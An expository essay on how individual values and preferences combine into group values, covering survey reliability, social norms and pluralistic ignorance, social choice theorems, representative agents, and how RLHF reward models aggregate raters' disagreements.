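National averages can be very precise even when compatriots disagree. Suppose that the intraclass correlation for a value is 0.10 and that a survey reaches 1,000 people in each country, which is realistic, since the three data sets above averaged between about 600 and 2,200. If the total variance is 1, the variance between countries is 0.10 and the variance within them is 0.90. Individual differences largely cancel out in an average of 1,000 people, leaving an error variance of only 0.90/1,000, or 0.0009. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between countries:

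reliability = 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.99

The reliability would be about 0.92 with 100 people per country and about 0.53 with ten. These figures account only for random sampling error. A mistranslated question would distort the average no matter how many people answered it.

By the same numbers, a person's country is a weak guide to her own values. Knowing it removes a tenth of the variance, so the standard deviation of her likely scores shrinks by only about 5 percent. Suppose one country is one standard deviation above the average country and another is one standard deviation below it. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the first will outscore a random person from the second about 68 percent of the time, so guessing by country is right only somewhat more often than a coin toss, which would be right 50 percent of the time.

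Ralston, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Are societal-level values still relevant measures in the twenty-first century businessworld?*, found that work values can vary widely within a country. They sorted 9,147 businesspeople from 39 societies into ten clusters by those values. In every society except Austria, no cluster held more than 32 percent of that society's respondents. The Americans were spread over nine clusters, with 8 to 15 percent in each. Earlier research had grouped countries by their average values. If those groups described individuals, most people from the same country would have been in the same cluster.

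About 85 percent of Austria's 104 respondents fell into one cluster, which included nobody from any other country. Austrians may have unusual work values, but a problem with the translation or with how the survey was run there could produce the same result.

In a second analysis, employees' own values predicted their behaviour at work much better than their society's values did. Ralston and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using averages to represent a whole workforce. That is good advice for anyone trying to predict what an employee will do. But averages can be very reliable even when individuals vary widely, so the clusters don't show that differences between national averages are meaningless.

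### What could the average be measuring?

The simplest view is that a society's values are just the average of its members' values, which makes them an aggregate attitude in Christian List's sense. *What Kinds of Value Motives* calls this the subjectivist approach and cites research in which such averages helped to predict individuals' moral attitudes. An advantage of the view is that it gives claims about a society's values a clear meaning. On this view, "Finland values equality more than Lithuania" means that Finns, on average, rate equality higher than Lithuanians do.

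Witte and colleagues object that an average may not describe anyone in the group. If half the people in one country live for excitement and half for security, while everyone in another is lukewarm about both, the two countries could have identical averages, although living in them would be very different. An average is a good summary when people resemble each other, as the items on a well-made test do. But people on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle have opposing priorities, which cancel out when averaged.

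They propose counting types of people instead. Their distribution approach starts with ten ideal profiles, each of which puts a different value first and ranks the others by their distance from it around the circle. The researcher correlates a respondent's scores with each profile and assigns her to the best match, or to a leftover class if no correlation reaches 0.50. The researcher then calculates the percentage of people in each class, ranks the classes within each country, and looks for the patterns that best account for differences between countries.

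Witte and colleagues found two such dimensions in two rounds of the European Social Survey, which together covered 30 countries. They call the dimensions Alteration versus Preservation and Amenability versus Dominance.

In the later round, they counted 32 percent of Finns as universalism types, compared with 2 percent of Lithuanians, the lowest share in any country. Power types were rare everywhere, and Russia had the highest share at 1.9 percent.

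But about 30 percent of respondents matched no type, with the share ranging from 18.7 percent in Sweden to 54 percent in Israel. In Germany, France and Great Britain, these respondents outnumbered every type. The share of universalism types in Germany rose from 20.7 to 27.7 percent between the two rounds, only two years apart. With around 3,000 respondents in each round, chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Since values are supposed to last, it seems more likely that many people were close to the border between two types than that so many Germans changed their values. Comparing ranks instead of shares reduces the problem, because universalism ranked second in Germany both times.

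Averages and distributions both summarise personal ratings, but Schwartz came to think that a society's culture is distinct from any such summary. According to Witte and colleagues, he argued in 2014 that culture is a latent construct, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and researchers have to infer it from its manifestations, such as written works and the knowledge that people pass on to each other. In his view, a society's ecology and history shape its culture, which in turn influences individuals' values. Averages of personal values are then only an indicator of the culture, as a temperature is an indicator of an infection.

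A low intraclass correlation is consistent with Schwartz's view. If culture is one weak influence among many on each person, people in the same society will differ a great deal, but averaging the values of a thousand of them will still reveal culture's influence. However, reliable differences between averages could also arise without any shared culture. An older population, for example, might rate tradition higher simply because older people do. To support Schwartz's view, researchers need to find patterns between societies that the personal values of their members don't explain.

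### Group differences without a matching personal trait

Psychologists have often reported that Westerners think more analytically and East Asians more holistically, with more attention to context and relationships. In *The Origin of Cultural Differences in Cognition*, Varnum, Grossmann and colleagues (2010) describe a popular explanation, that Westerners are more independent and East Asians more interdependent. If these were also personal traits, someone who scored as interdependent on one test should tend to do so on others.

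Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2010), in *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences*, tested whether measures that distinguish cultural groups also correlate with one another among individuals. They used ten measures of independence and ten of thinking style. Gonzalez, a co-author, recalls in *If you find a correlation at the cultural level* (2011) that the project began with a puzzling pattern of correlations. The measures of independence distinguished between groups as expected, but the correlations among them were negligible, so a person's score on one barely predicted her score on another. The results for thinking style were similar. Na and colleagues conclude that a measure can be valid for comparing groups without being valid for comparing individuals.

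This is evidence against treating a group as if it were one large person, but it is weaker evidence that a single cultural system produces the group differences. When a study compares only two groups, any measures on which their averages differ will correlate perfectly across the groups, even if each difference has a separate cause, such as schooling or wealth.

### Honour around the Mediterranean

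A more direct test is to ask people what their society values as well as what they value themselves. *Are Mediterranean Societies “Cultures of Honor?”* (Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues, 2024) did this with 2,942 students from 11 societies. The students rated 22 statements, including one that people should not allow others to insult their family. They gave their own opinion and then said how far most people in their society would agree. Vignoles and colleagues treated the men and women of each society as separate samples, giving 22 groups.

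The table shows scores for honour and for face, a set of values that includes humility and good relationships. Zero is the average of the five regions.

| Region | Honour: seen as the norm | Honour: personal | Face: seen as the norm | Face: personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| South-east Europe | 0.06 | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.48 |
| Latin Europe | −0.17 | −0.53 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
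| UK and US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| East Asia | −0.46 | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.22 |

Personal and perceived values match on honour in the Middle East and North Africa, but not on face. Psychologists usually describe East Asian societies as face cultures, and the East Asian students agreed that face was the norm around them, but they didn't personally endorse it more than students elsewhere did. A researcher who averaged personal ratings would have concluded that the face cultures were in the Middle East and North Africa.

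These scores don't seem to be specific to student samples. Vignoles and colleagues put the same honour questions to 5,471 adults from 14 societies. Among the 22 groups that appeared in both studies, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.90 for perceived norms and 0.82 for personal values. Honour formed one dimension between groups but two within them, where defending the family's reputation was separate from self-promotion and retaliation.

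Vignoles and colleagues then examined four psychological tendencies that earlier work had linked to Mediterranean societies. Perceived honour norms statistically accounted for two of them: feeling emotions such as pride and anger more strongly than emotions such as closeness and shame, and remembering events as if watching oneself from outside. Perceived norms didn't account for the other two, which were drawing oneself larger than one's friends and a closer link between happiness and emotions such as pride. Personal honour values didn't account for any of the four.

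This fits the idea of a normative system that personal endorsement doesn't capture, but the evidence is not clear-cut. Groups with stronger personal honour values also tended to show both tendencies that perceived norms explained. Personal values did not explain the regional difference because the Mediterranean groups, taken together, did not clearly hold them more strongly than the other groups did. The overall difference between Mediterranean and other groups in remembering events from an outside perspective was not statistically significant in this analysis. Perceived and personal honour values also correlated at 0.65 across only 22 groups, so their effects are hard to separate.

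The pattern changed again among people in the same group, where students who personally approved of self-promotion and retaliation were more prone to pride and anger, but students who believed more strongly than their peers that their society prized honour were not. One explanation is that everyone in a society lives under the same norms, whatever they think of them, so norms shape differences between societies while personal values shape differences within them. Alternatively, some other feature of these societies, such as weak courts or intense competition for status, might produce both the perceived norms and the emotions.

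Perceived norms are also averages, but of what people believe about one another, and a whole population can be wrong about what most of its members value. Vignoles and colleagues treat respondents as informants about their society, and caution that these reports may not be accurate estimates of what other people value.

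## Can a group uphold a norm that most members reject?

If most members of a group are wrong about what the others value, they may all follow a rule that few of them like. They will look to an outsider as if they agree with it.

### Why people follow norms

Suppose everyone at the engineering firm answers work emails at ten in the evening. They could have different reasons for doing so, though the visitor might conclude that they all value dedication. One employee may care about diligence in everything she does, which is a personal value. Another may think it wrong to keep a client waiting, which is a personal moral rule. A third may like to clear his inbox before bed, and if most of his colleagues like this too, the firm has a shared habit. A fourth may be following a social norm, answering because her colleagues do and because she believes they would think less of her if she didn't.

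In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from other shared behaviour by asking what someone would do if others stopped. She would still brush her teeth, because she has her own reasons for it, and she would still be repelled by the idea of killing in a place without laws. If their colleagues stopped answering emails at night, the first three employees would probably carry on, but the fourth would be glad to stop. The test is imperfect, because Bicchieri accepts that even deep moral commitments can give way when violence is normal around people, as the memories of concentration camp survivors and SS officers suggest.

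For Cristina Bicchieri, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people follow the rule only if they also believe that others might punish or reward them. Driving on the right is only a convention, because drivers who expect everyone else to keep right need no further reason to do so.

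A norm can meet these conditions even if no one approves of it. Bicchieri describes a community where many women dislike wearing the veil and don't think anyone ought to wear it. If each of them believes that most people expect it of her as a religious duty, they will all wear it. Other norms have sincere support because people find the expectations behind them reasonable. The members of a group can therefore all follow a norm whether all, some or none of them privately approve of it.

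To explain why norms last, Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cares only about her own payoff does best by defecting, whatever the other player does, although both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then defecting against a cooperator, and likes cooperating with a defector least. She therefore wants to do whatever the other player does. Two such people can settle into either cooperation or defection, and neither will want to change alone. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so their conduct depends on what they expect of each other.

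### How a group can be wrong about itself

Suppose the firm's founders sincerely believed in answering emails at night. New employees saw the replies and assumed their colleagues approved. Each newcomer had doubts but answered too, and said nothing for fear of looking lazy. Her replies then led the next newcomer to make the same assumption. By the time the founders retired, it was possible that nobody at the firm believed in the practice but everyone thought the others did.

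The mistake arises because people explain their own conduct differently from the same conduct in others. An employee knows that she answers because of pressure, but she cannot see her colleagues' doubts, so she takes their replies as sincere. Psychologists call this mistake pluralistic ignorance. A frank conversation would expose it, but she stays quiet out of the same fear that makes her answer. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) describes an extreme case in which everybody endorses a norm in public although most people dislike it, and their public endorsement strengthens it.

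An unpopular norm can also survive when members know that most of them reject it. If a few managers punish people who ignore emails at night, the staff may obey the rule even though they know their colleagues hate it.

### Drinking on campus

*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) summarises a 1993 study of pluralistic ignorance by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller. Students from all four years of college rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than both the average student and their own friends. They also overestimated how uniform other students' views were.

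Most students can't be right that they are much less comfortable than the average student, if the sample is representative and the average is a fair summary. They might have misjudged how comfortable others are, or understated their own comfort because they were answering a researcher.

In an earlier survey, Perkins and Berkowitz asked students to choose among five statements about drinking. Almost two-thirds chose a moderate one, that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 percent chose either of the two more permissive statements, but over 60 percent thought one of them described the general attitude on campus.

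Prentice and Miller also found that male students' own attitudes moved over time towards what they wrongly believed was the average position. A norm that begins with little private support can therefore gain some, and a researcher who arrives later may find that people sincerely hold the value.

Schroeder and Prentice tested whether teaching students that they overestimate each other's comfort with drinking would change their behaviour. During their first weeks at Princeton, 452 new students joined one of two kinds of hour-long discussion. In one, they saw evidence of the misperception and talked about its causes. In the other, they discussed how to make responsible personal decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students from the first kind of discussion reported drinking significantly less than the others.

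The students may have drunk less because they now thought their peers approved of less drinking, or because they felt less pressure to match what their peers approved of. The results suggested that the pressure had weakened. However, Schroeder and Prentice relied on students' own reports of how much they drank, and students who had just learned that heavy drinking was less popular than it seemed might have been more willing to report drinking moderately. The study also had no untreated group for comparison, because the university wanted every student to take part in a discussion.

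### Saudi men and women's work

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied a higher-stakes norm about women working outside the home. In 2017 they recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, where husbands commonly make the final decision on whether their wives work. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. They answered anonymously on their phones whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room had agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card.

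Across all sessions, 87 percent agreed, but the average guess was 63 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the men guessed too low. The researchers then told a random half of all the men the true figure for their session and offered every man a choice between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, they phoned the men to ask what had happened since.

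| Outcome | Men not told the figure | Men told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife has since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife has since interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now works outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, but the other differences are unlikely to be. The rise in sign-ups came from men who had underestimated support, as expected if the correction mattered, although the difference between them and the other men was not statistically significant. The later results depend on husbands' reports and cover about three-quarters of the original sample. Even so, the men who had received the figure still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support months later.

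In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 Saudi women a choice between a day of telephone interviewing from home and a day of face-to-face interviewing in shopping malls, which paid 20 percent more. It told a random group of the women that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women's right to work outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18 percent to about 33 percent. More of them also turned up to do the work, according to the company's records.

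These experiments are good evidence that beliefs about other people's opinions affect conduct, but weaker evidence that nearly all the men wanted their own wives to work. A man can think that women should be allowed to work outside the home and still prefer that his wife did not. About two-thirds of the men who knew the true figure still took the gift card. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later study of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. The size of the misperception may therefore depend on which opinion researchers ask about.

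### Similar people, opposite outcomes

Bicchieri's conditions refer to "enough" other people, and individuals differ in how many that is. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled the effects of such differences. A person's threshold is the number of others who have to act before she will. In his example, there are 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join in, and the two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2. The riot grows this way until all 100 have joined.

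If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet one person acts instead of 100. A newspaper would probably report a violent mob in the first case and a lone vandal among peaceful citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

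Granovetter's crowd is unusually sensitive to the replacement of one member, because each person's action depends on one particular other person. If ten people had been willing to start the riot, replacing one of them might have made no difference. But the example shows that a group's conduct can depend on exactly how its members' thresholds are distributed, which can't be worked out from their average. A person's threshold is also distinct from their values. One person may join early because she is angry, and another because he doesn't mind being arrested.

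Thresholds also affect how conventions and norms collapse. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) reviews an experiment based on the naming game, which researchers have also run with AI agents. People settled on a shared name for an object, then a planted minority pushed for a different one. The minority succeeded every time it made up at least 25 percent of the group and never when it was smaller. In another experiment, a simulation put the tipping point at 35 percent and correctly predicted in 23 of 24 cases whether the group would switch.

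Andrighetto and Vriens caution that most such models concern conventions, where people mainly want to match each other. If the first few people at the engineering firm to stop answering emails at night risked their promotions, a much larger minority might have to stop before the rest did.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a group can end up with a pattern that few members would have chosen, even without a norm. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), he placed two kinds of coin alternately on a chessboard, leaving the corners empty. Each coin stood for a resident who was content if somewhat more than a third of their neighbours were of the same kind. Everyone was content in this arrangement. For example, a resident away from the edge had eight neighbours, and the four diagonal ones were of the same kind.

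Schelling then removed some coins at random, added a few, and moved any discontented resident to an empty square with enough similar neighbours. A resident who loses two of the four similar neighbours is left with two out of six, which is too few, and moves away. Similar residents nearby then have one fewer neighbour of their own kind, and some of them may move too. The process usually ends in large clusters of one kind, although every resident would have been content to be in a local minority.

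Someone who saw the final board might wrongly conclude that the residents wanted to live apart. The same conclusion about a segregated city could also be wrong, but Schelling's model doesn't show that mild preferences caused segregation in any actual city. Discriminatory laws, strong prejudice and differences in income can also cause segregation.

### What evidence separates a norm from a value?

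The most direct approach is to compare what people say in public with what they say in private. Anonymity helps people answer candidly, but they may not trust it, so Bursztyn and colleagues gave some men in their national survey a list of policy statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Other men received the same list plus the statement about women's work. The difference between the average counts implied that 80 percent agreed with the extra statement, close to the 82 percent who said so when asked directly.

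Bicchieri and colleagues recommend another method for sensitive topics such as child marriage. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands tails, and answers truthfully if it lands heads. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether it is good for girls to marry before 18, and 300 say "no". About 500 people will have answered truthfully, so roughly 60 percent of the population disapprove. The method protects individuals because nobody can tell whether a "yes" reflects the respondent's view or the coin toss. But it works only if people follow the instructions, and it does not show which people disapprove.

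Researchers can also look at what people do when nobody is watching. An employee who answers night-time emails only when ignoring them would be noticed is probably responding to the risk of disapproval. If she answers even when nobody would notice, she may value diligence, have formed a habit, or accept that her colleagues' expectations are fair. The absence of a behaviour also doesn't prove that there is no norm. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that neighbours could not offer help that would have to be repaid. A visitor would have seen little mutual aid, even though people were hiding because of a norm of returning favours.

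Standard surveys often ask people what they think is right but not what they believe others think is right. Bicchieri and colleagues recommend asking both, and paying for accurate guesses so that people don't just project their own opinions onto others. In an experiment they describe, one player proposed how to divide $10 with another. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8, or let a coin toss decide between them. On average, proposers guessed that 79 percent of the other players would consider the coin toss fair, but only 52 percent did. Proposers were more likely to choose the toss if they thought more people considered it fair. Since the toss gave proposers more money on average than an equal split, some may have believed what suited them, so their choices might explain their expectations rather than result from them.

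One person's report of what a society expects is also a rough guide to those expectations. Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?*, asked students in eight countries which values their society expected them to hold and which it left them to choose. The average answers in each country helped predict students' moral attitudes, which fits the view that culture is partly a system of norms. Individual students' answers did not help predict them. With only eight countries, though, many other national differences could explain the result.

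To find out whether an expectation causes behaviour, researchers have to change the expectation, as Bursztyn and colleagues did, and see whether behaviour changes too. When that isn't practical, they can describe an imaginary situation, vary what the other people in it do or approve of, and ask respondents how they would act. Liu and Lapinski (2024), in *Cultural influences on the effects of social norm appeals*, gave 1,449 people in China and the United States messages about how common or widely approved it was to avoid wasting food. The messages changed people's beliefs about the norm, and those beliefs predicted their intentions more strongly in China than in the United States. But respondents can state an intention in a survey without having to act on it, and even those who sincerely intend to waste less food may not do so.

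## What is lost when many people's preferences are combined into one?

Suppose a researcher gets past fear and misperception and learns exactly what every member of a group privately prefers. She still has to combine those preferences into one before she can report what the group prefers. A procedure for doing this is called an aggregation rule, and the most familiar is majority voting.

### Condorcet's cycle

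In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that majority voting can give inconsistent results even when every voter is consistent. For example, the engineering firm's three directors might rank three uses for a surplus like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Donation | Bonuses | Equipment |
| Personnel | Bonuses | Equipment | Donation |
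| Engineering | Equipment | Donation | Bonuses |

On a three-member board, two members prefer a donation to bonuses, two prefer bonuses to equipment, and two prefer equipment to a donation. Each option loses to another by majority vote, so the board has no favourite.

If the directors vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the outcome. When they start with the donation against bonuses, the donation wins and then loses to equipment. When they start with bonuses against equipment, bonuses win and then lose to the donation. A visitor who hears that the firm gave its surplus to charity might call the firm generous, but the same directors would have bought equipment if they had voted in a different order.

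Not every disagreement produces a cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority preferences are consistent if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. He assumed an odd number of voters to avoid ties. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, suggests checking that no such line exists for Condorcet's three voters. On a line of three options, nobody can rank the middle one last. But each of the three uses for the surplus is some director's last choice, so none can go in the middle.

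### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's example leaves open whether some better rule would avoid the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet a short list of conditions that each seem reasonable. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets them out, and in plain words they are:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
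- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

With at least three options and a finite number of people, every rule breaks at least one of these conditions. Majority voting breaks the second. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, breaks the fourth, because voters who move a third option up or down can change which of two others comes out ahead.

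When members disagree, the group's will can depend on the rule used to combine their preferences as well as on the preferences themselves. An observer who reports that the board prefers equipment should therefore be able to name the rule that produced that result.

The theorem does not imply that groups never have a clear preference. If all three directors put the donation first, any sensible rule will agree. Nor does it imply that an organisation can't act consistently. A board can let its chair break every cycle, for instance, as long as it accepts the extra power this gives her. (Majorities can also contradict themselves on logically connected questions, which is a separate problem.)

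Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings, so a director who barely prefers the donation to bonuses counts the same as one who cares only about the donation.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi reached a more positive result in 1955 by considering how strongly people prefer things, which he inferred from their preferences between gambles. A director who thinks bonuses are nearly as good as a donation, and who ranks equipment last, will choose bonuses for certain over a 50-50 gamble between the donation and equipment. We can use her choices between gambles to assign each option a number, called its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

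Harsanyi assumed that every member's preferences between gambles fit this pattern, that the group's preferences fit it too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Everyone must also agree on the probabilities. He proved that the group's utility for any option x is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

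W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

The indifference assumption means that only the members' utilities can affect the group's utility. The members' utilities and the group's utility also average in the same way across gambles, so a fair coin toss between two outcomes is worth halfway between them to each member and to the group. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the group also prefers whatever every member prefers, the weights can't all be zero or all be negative.

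Taking into account how strongly the directors prefer each option can settle their disagreement. Suppose each gives 10 points to their first choice and 0 to their last. The finance director gives 9 to her second choice, bonuses, while the other two give 1 to theirs. If each director's scores count equally, bonuses get 19 points and the other options get 11 each.

But Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. If the engineering director's preferences count three times as much, equipment wins with a weighted total of 31. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so equal weights have no clear meaning until somebody decides how to compare one person's gains with another's.

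Critics have also questioned the assumption that a group should treat gambles as an individual does. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this assumption leaves no room for fair procedures. If two patients need the same kidney equally, adding up their preferences with equal weights gives the same total whether a coin toss decides who gets it or it goes straight to the first patient. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

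### The representative consumer

Economists have often assumed that a whole population behaves like one rational person. They model a single "representative" consumer whose purchases match the combined purchases of millions of different consumers. Alan Kirman (1992) argues in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this approach is unjustified and usually misleading.

His argument starts from results that Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s. In their model, people bring goods to a market and trade them for whatever they like best among what they can afford. Only three properties of each person's demand are sure to carry over to total demand: a small change in prices causes only a small change in demand, the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, and doubling every price leaves demand unchanged.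 As long as no price is too close to zero, any pattern of total demand with these properties could come from some group of perfectly consistent consumers.

A population may buy one collection of goods when it could have afforded another, and later buy the second when it could have afforded the first. A consistent individual would never do this. Kirman and Koch proved in 1986 that it can happen even when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

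Even when a population's purchases match those of one consistent consumer, that consumer's preferences can be a poor guide to what people want. Kirman describes an example that Michael Jerison constructed in 1984, in which two people each receive a fixed share of their total income, and a single "representative" consumer always buys what the two buy together. When Jerison compares two situations with different prices and incomes, the representative prefers the first, but both people prefer the second.

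This can happen because the representative's preferences go beyond the choices people have made. If both people prefer what they buy in the second situation, neither could have afforded it in the first, or they would have bought it then. Together, they couldn't have afforded the second total either, so in the first situation they weren't choosing between the two totals. An economist infers the representative's preference between the totals from purchases at other prices, without considering how the two people divided the goods.

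*Beyond the Mean* (2024) distinguishes a positive representative consumer, who matches a population's average choices, from a normative one, who also tracks its average welfare. The two can differ greatly. Jerison, in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, describes a community with equal incomes in which one price doubles. Compensating everyone for the increase takes 50 percent more total income than the representative would need. He also shows that a gap this large is impossible under some conditions, such as when people's shares of income are fixed and they buy more of every good as they get richer.

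Harsanyi's weighted sum does not guarantee a representative who resembles the members. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that a representative shares the structure of its members' preferences only under strong restrictions on their utility functions. Suppose one person's valuation of a benefit falls by 50 percent with each year of delay, while another's falls by 10 percent. Their average valuation is 70 percent of the original after one year, 53 percent after two and about 43 percent after three, so it falls by a smaller proportion each year even though each person's valuation falls by a constant proportion.

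If the pair follows this average, it will take £10 now over £13 next year, because £13 is worth £9.10 after a year's delay. But it will plan to wait for £13 in three years instead of taking £10 in two, then change its mind when the two years are up. Neither person would change their mind like this, because the impatient one always takes the £10 and the patient one always waits.

A group's total behaviour can also be orderly when its members' behaviour is not. Kirman cites work by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which total demand is well behaved because people's preferences differ widely, even if each person does no more than stay within a budget. The fact that a population looks rational is therefore weak evidence that its members are rational.

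### How a reward model combines its raters

Companies that train chatbots also have to combine many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters or annotators compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A program called a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, and the company then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

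The usual reward model assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer a to answer b depends only on their scores, u(a) and u(b):

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

When two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split, and when one leads by a point, it predicts that about 73 percent of choices will favour that answer. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. (Researchers also fit such scores to the choices that language models make.) The formula does not include the rater's identity, so it treats disagreement as random noise around a single shared opinion.

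Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters really disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or how they understood the question. They proved that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to one of the others.

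Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the score predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. This stops when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers end up ranked by how often they won.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the underlying mathematics is much older than RLHF and goes back to Ernst Zermelo. The proof assumes unlimited data and lets each answer have any score, so real reward models only approximate the result.

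Suppose that 60 percent of raters rank answer A over B over C, and 40 percent rank B over C over A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins both its majority votes and is the first choice of most raters, but the reward model puts B first. The fitted scores predict that raters will choose B over A about 58 percent of the time, but they actually do so 40 percent of the time. A chatbot that prefers B may therefore not have learned that preference from a majority of raters.

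The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would win by 60 percent to 40. The 60 percent could exploit this by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40 percent and put A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

### Is the majority's answer better?

B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 percent of raters rank A last. If the majority only slightly prefers A and the minority strongly dislikes it, B would also have the higher average utility. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers. The classic complaint is that the method favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

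But the Borda count can also neglect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the 80 percent who are well off and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20 percent. Mentioning them would raise average utility by 3.2 units, but 80 percent of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out.

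Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons of this kind, even with an unlimited number of them. For example, a population that is indifferent between two answers can produce the same even split as one in which two groups strongly prefer opposite answers.

Halpern and colleagues describe ways to collect more informative data. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out what types of rater exist and how common each type is. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

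### How pooling choices change the result

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that RLHF's result depends on which pairs of answers raters compare. In Condorcet's cycle, for example, a reward model trained equally on every pair would give all three options the same score. If the directors compared only the donation with bonuses and bonuses with equipment, the donation would score highest, although two of the three directors prefer equipment to the donation.

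Near-duplicates can also change the result. Suppose the data contain four slightly different wordings of answer A, and raters split evenly between them. Each version of A now wins 54 percent of its comparisons on average and B wins 52 percent, so A moves into first place even though no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but researchers must decide how similar two answers have to be to count as close.

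Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and others that RLHF also follows the majority on each pair if only one person labels each comparison. But the majority in the data is then that one person's choice, which may differ from what most raters would choose.

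Majority rule can still produce cycles. The same paper cites a 2025 result by Liu and others that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. This must depend on how their preferences vary, since annotators who all agree never produce a cycle. But a chatbot can give a vast number of answers, which leaves far more room for cycles than a board's choice between three options.

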